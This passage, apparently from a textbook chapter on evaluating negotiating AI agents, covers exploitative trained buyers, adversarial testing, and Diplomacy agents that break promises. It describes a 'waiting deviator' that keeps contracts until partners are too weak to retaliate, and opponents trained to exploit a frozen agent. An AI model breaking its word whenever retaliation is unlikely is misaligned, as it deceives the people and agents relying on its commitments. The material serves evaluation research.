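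Each completed deal has a total gain of 1 on this scale, so the table also shows roughly what the seller received. The GPT-5.4 seller got about 0.73 per negotiation from a GPT-5.4 buyer and 0.34 from the trained buyer. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the trained buyer raised the payoff of the buyer's principal by 0.23 and lowered the seller's by 0.39. A principal that valued the seller's payoff at more than about 0.58 times its own would prefer the untrained GPT-5.4. The study doesn't report the seller's loss, only the buyer's reward.

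The researchers also changed the Qwen seller's manner. When the seller begged, the trained buyer earned a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer earned 0.50 when the seller was insulting and 0.12 when it refused almost everything. Resisting begging is an advantage when the begging is a tactic, as it was here, since the seller's costs hadn't changed. It would be a fault if the begging reflected real losses and the buyer was supposed to care about them. To tell these cases apart, a designer can show the buyer a verified cost, vary that cost and the begging independently, and check that the buyer responds to the cost, as a caring buyer should.

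An agent's own vulnerability is harder to measure, because ordinary partners may never find the weakness. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted false accounts of the rules only after a much smaller model had trained against it. To test an agent, the tester can freeze it, train an opponent to maximise the opponent's own payoff against it, and compare the agent's payoff at the start and end of training. One failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is robust, so the tester should repeat the training with different random seeds and report how long each run lasted.

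### Broken agreements

Software can enforce a contract between simulated agents by changing their rewards, but many real promises have no such guarantee. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied agreements with and without this guarantee in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, trying to control most of its supply centres. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise.

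Kramár and colleagues started with agents trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning, without communication. Each agent had a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that estimated every player's chance of winning. The researchers froze both networks and added negotiation algorithms for two protocols.

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract each pair of players can make is peace for the next turn, which means neither may attack the other's units or enter its supply centres. The contract takes effect if both propose it. An agent simulates the next turn many times with and without the contract, and proposes it if its own average chance of winning is higher with it.

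In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every move that two players will make next turn. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the other players, then chooses among all the contracts it has proposed or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a one-sided proposal is likely to fail. The agents therefore score each contract by multiplying the two players' gains in their chances of winning, which is the Nash solution.

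Suppose A has a 10% chance of winning without a deal and B has 20%. One contract would raise these to 16% and 22%, and another to 13% and 25%. The products of the gains are 6 × 2 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15, so the second contract scores higher. But "without a deal" is hard to define with seven players, because A might sign with C instead. If a deal with C would give A 14%, the second contract is worse for A than that deal, and only the first remains acceptable. Kramár and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly simulates which deals the other pairs would make and updates each player's chance of winning without the contract to match.

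With binding contracts, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated deviators assumed that their partner would keep the contract, then compared their best move that kept it with their best move overall. They broke the contract if doing so looked even slightly better. These deviators won two to three times as often as negotiators that always kept their word. Agents that look cooperative when software enforces their promises may therefore be easy to exploit when it doesn't, so designers should run the same test with and without enforcement.

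One defence was to stop negotiating with a deviator for the rest of the game. A stronger one was to sanction it. After player j breaks a contract with player i, the sanctioning agent chooses moves to maximise

Vᵢ − α·Vⱼ

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the two players' estimated chances of winning and α is 1. This is a concern weight that is 0 until the breach and −1 from then on. A sanctioning agent will give up three percentage points of its own chance of winning if that costs the deviator more than three. Unlike an agent that is always spiteful, it loses nothing with partners that keep their promises. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

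Those deviators broke contracts at the first opportunity, which made them easy to punish. Kramár and colleagues therefore built one that kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was above one threshold and the strength of the players who might retaliate was below another. They tried a grid of values for the two thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games for each combination against six sanctioning agents.

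| Best waiting deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins, relative to a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The threat of sanctions thus made the deviator honest nearly all the time, although nobody gave it a preference for honesty. Overall, it won only 1.7% more games, which in a seven-player game adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of winning. It won over half the games in which it broke a contract, but that doesn't measure how much the breach helped, because it chose moments when it was already strong.

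The deviator had only two adjustable numbers, and a more flexible one might do better. The deviator's near-perfect record also shows why an average rate of kept promises is a weak test. An agent that keeps 99.8% of its contracts may break exactly those where its partner is too weak to respond. The tester should vary the partner's ability to retaliate and the number of turns left, and compare the breach rates. An agent that really cares about its partner should keep its word under all these conditions unless the temptation is very large, while one that responds only to threats will start breaking contracts near the end.

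Sanctioning isn't fully stable either. Once someone has broken a contract, a sanctioning agent would usually be more likely to win if it ignored the breach and went back to maximising its own chance. Punishing hurts both it and the deviator, and benefits the five other players. Punishment is useful because it deters breaches, but agents that keep learning from their own wins could learn to leave the punishing to others, or to break contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities and found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. They suggest playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or adding reputations or a court.

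Some promises go unfulfilled even though nobody cheats. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade. Software checks each signed deal, then calculates how many goods arrive, given what the exporter can produce. Suppose two importers each have a signed deal for 60 units, but the exporter can make only 80. With equal priority, each gets 40. A tester who counted signed deals would record two successes, and one who compared promises with deliveries might wrongly accuse the exporter of cheating.

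In one set of experiments, a prompted language model reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 on the benchmark's 100-point index of economic health. An agent that changed its strategy after seeing what earlier deals had delivered scored 68.8. Tests of agents that trade real goods or services should measure what each side ends up with and record whether any shortfall was the agent's choice.

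### Judging agents within a population

Whether an agent gains or loses by breaking promises depends on how many other agents punish it, so its score depends on which opponents the tester chose. Empirical game analysis addresses this by working out which agents would remain in use if everyone could choose among them. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied this method in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* to language models that divide a set of items they value differently. They treated each model as a single strategy, however complicated its behaviour, estimated a payoff table for the models and found the table's equilibria.

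For example, suppose a tester has three types of agent. A keeper always keeps its agreements and ignores its partner's breaches, a breaker breaks its agreements, and a sanctioner keeps its agreements but punishes a partner that doesn't. The tester runs every pairing many times and gets these average payoffs, invented for illustration, for the agent in each row.

| Agent | Against keeper | Against breaker | Against sanctioner | Simple average |
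|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 50 | 20 | 50 | 40.0 |
| Breaker | 70 | 30 | 25 | 41.7 |
| Sanctioner | 50 | 15 | 50 | 38.3 |

The breaker has the best simple average and the sanctioner the worst, but that average is calculated as if a third of all partners were keepers. Principals wouldn't go on deploying keepers if most other agents were breakers.

If everyone deploys sanctioners, each principal gets 50. A principal that switches to a breaker gets 25, and one that switches to a keeper still gets 50, so this is an equilibrium. When the tester scores the agents against this population, the breaker comes last. If everyone deploys breakers, each principal gets 30. Switching to a keeper lowers this to 20, and switching to a sanctioner lowers it to 15, so this is also an equilibrium, but here the breaker comes first. The tester has to report both rankings, because the tester can't tell from the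 table alone which population will develop.

The table also reproduces the weakness that Kramár and colleagues found. In a population of sanctioners, keepers earn as much as sanctioners do, so keepers can become more common. Once keepers make up more than five ninths of the population, breakers earn more than 50. After breakers appear, keepers earn more than sanctioners because punishing reduces sanctioners' earnings, and the remaining protection against breakers disappears.

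The entries are estimates, and small differences between them can matter. Keepers and sanctioners differ by only 5 points against breakers. If individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 25, then with 100 negotiations per pairing the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so we can't be confident which agent does better. With 1,000 negotiations per pairing, it falls to about 1.1 points. The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of agents, so comparing many agents this precisely takes a very large number of negotiations.

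An equilibrium of the table also accounts only for the agents in it. To check whether another agent could do better, the tester can train a new one against the equilibrium population and add it as another row and column. If it earns more than the agents already there, the old equilibrium fails and the tester solves the larger table for a new one. Kramár and colleagues' waiting deviator was such an agent, and its small advantage showed that the sanctioning population wasn't quite in equilibrium.

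If the agents have concern weights, the tester must decide which payoffs to enter in the table. The table describes a choice made by the principals, so it should contain the payoffs they care about. For a company that wants profit, the tester should enter the material payoff, even if the company's agent learned from a total utility that included the other side's payoff.

### What a report should contain

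Someone who wants to compare two negotiating agents, or decide whether to deploy one, needs at least the following measurements:

- The protocol, including who makes offers, how many they may make, what each side knows, whether the agents can exchange messages and whether promises bind them.
- Each side's discount factor and disagreement payoff. The report should also state whether delay really costs anything or is only a number in the prompt.
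- The material payoff of each side separately, with failed talks included. Total utility can hide exploitation. An agent with a concern weight of 0.5 that gets 20 of 100 points has a total utility of 60, while a selfish agent with an even split has only 50.
- The share of worthwhile deals that the agents close, and how often each side accepts a deal worse than none.
- Cross-play results in both roles against agents from other developers, both weaker and stronger, with the number of negotiations and the standard errors.
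- The frozen agent's payoff against an opponent trained to exploit it, with the length of that training and the result of every run.
- The rate of false statements about checkable facts, and how far the agent's offers move in response to claims it can't check.
- The share of promises kept when the partner can retaliate and when it can't, and how much of what the agent promised the other side actually received.
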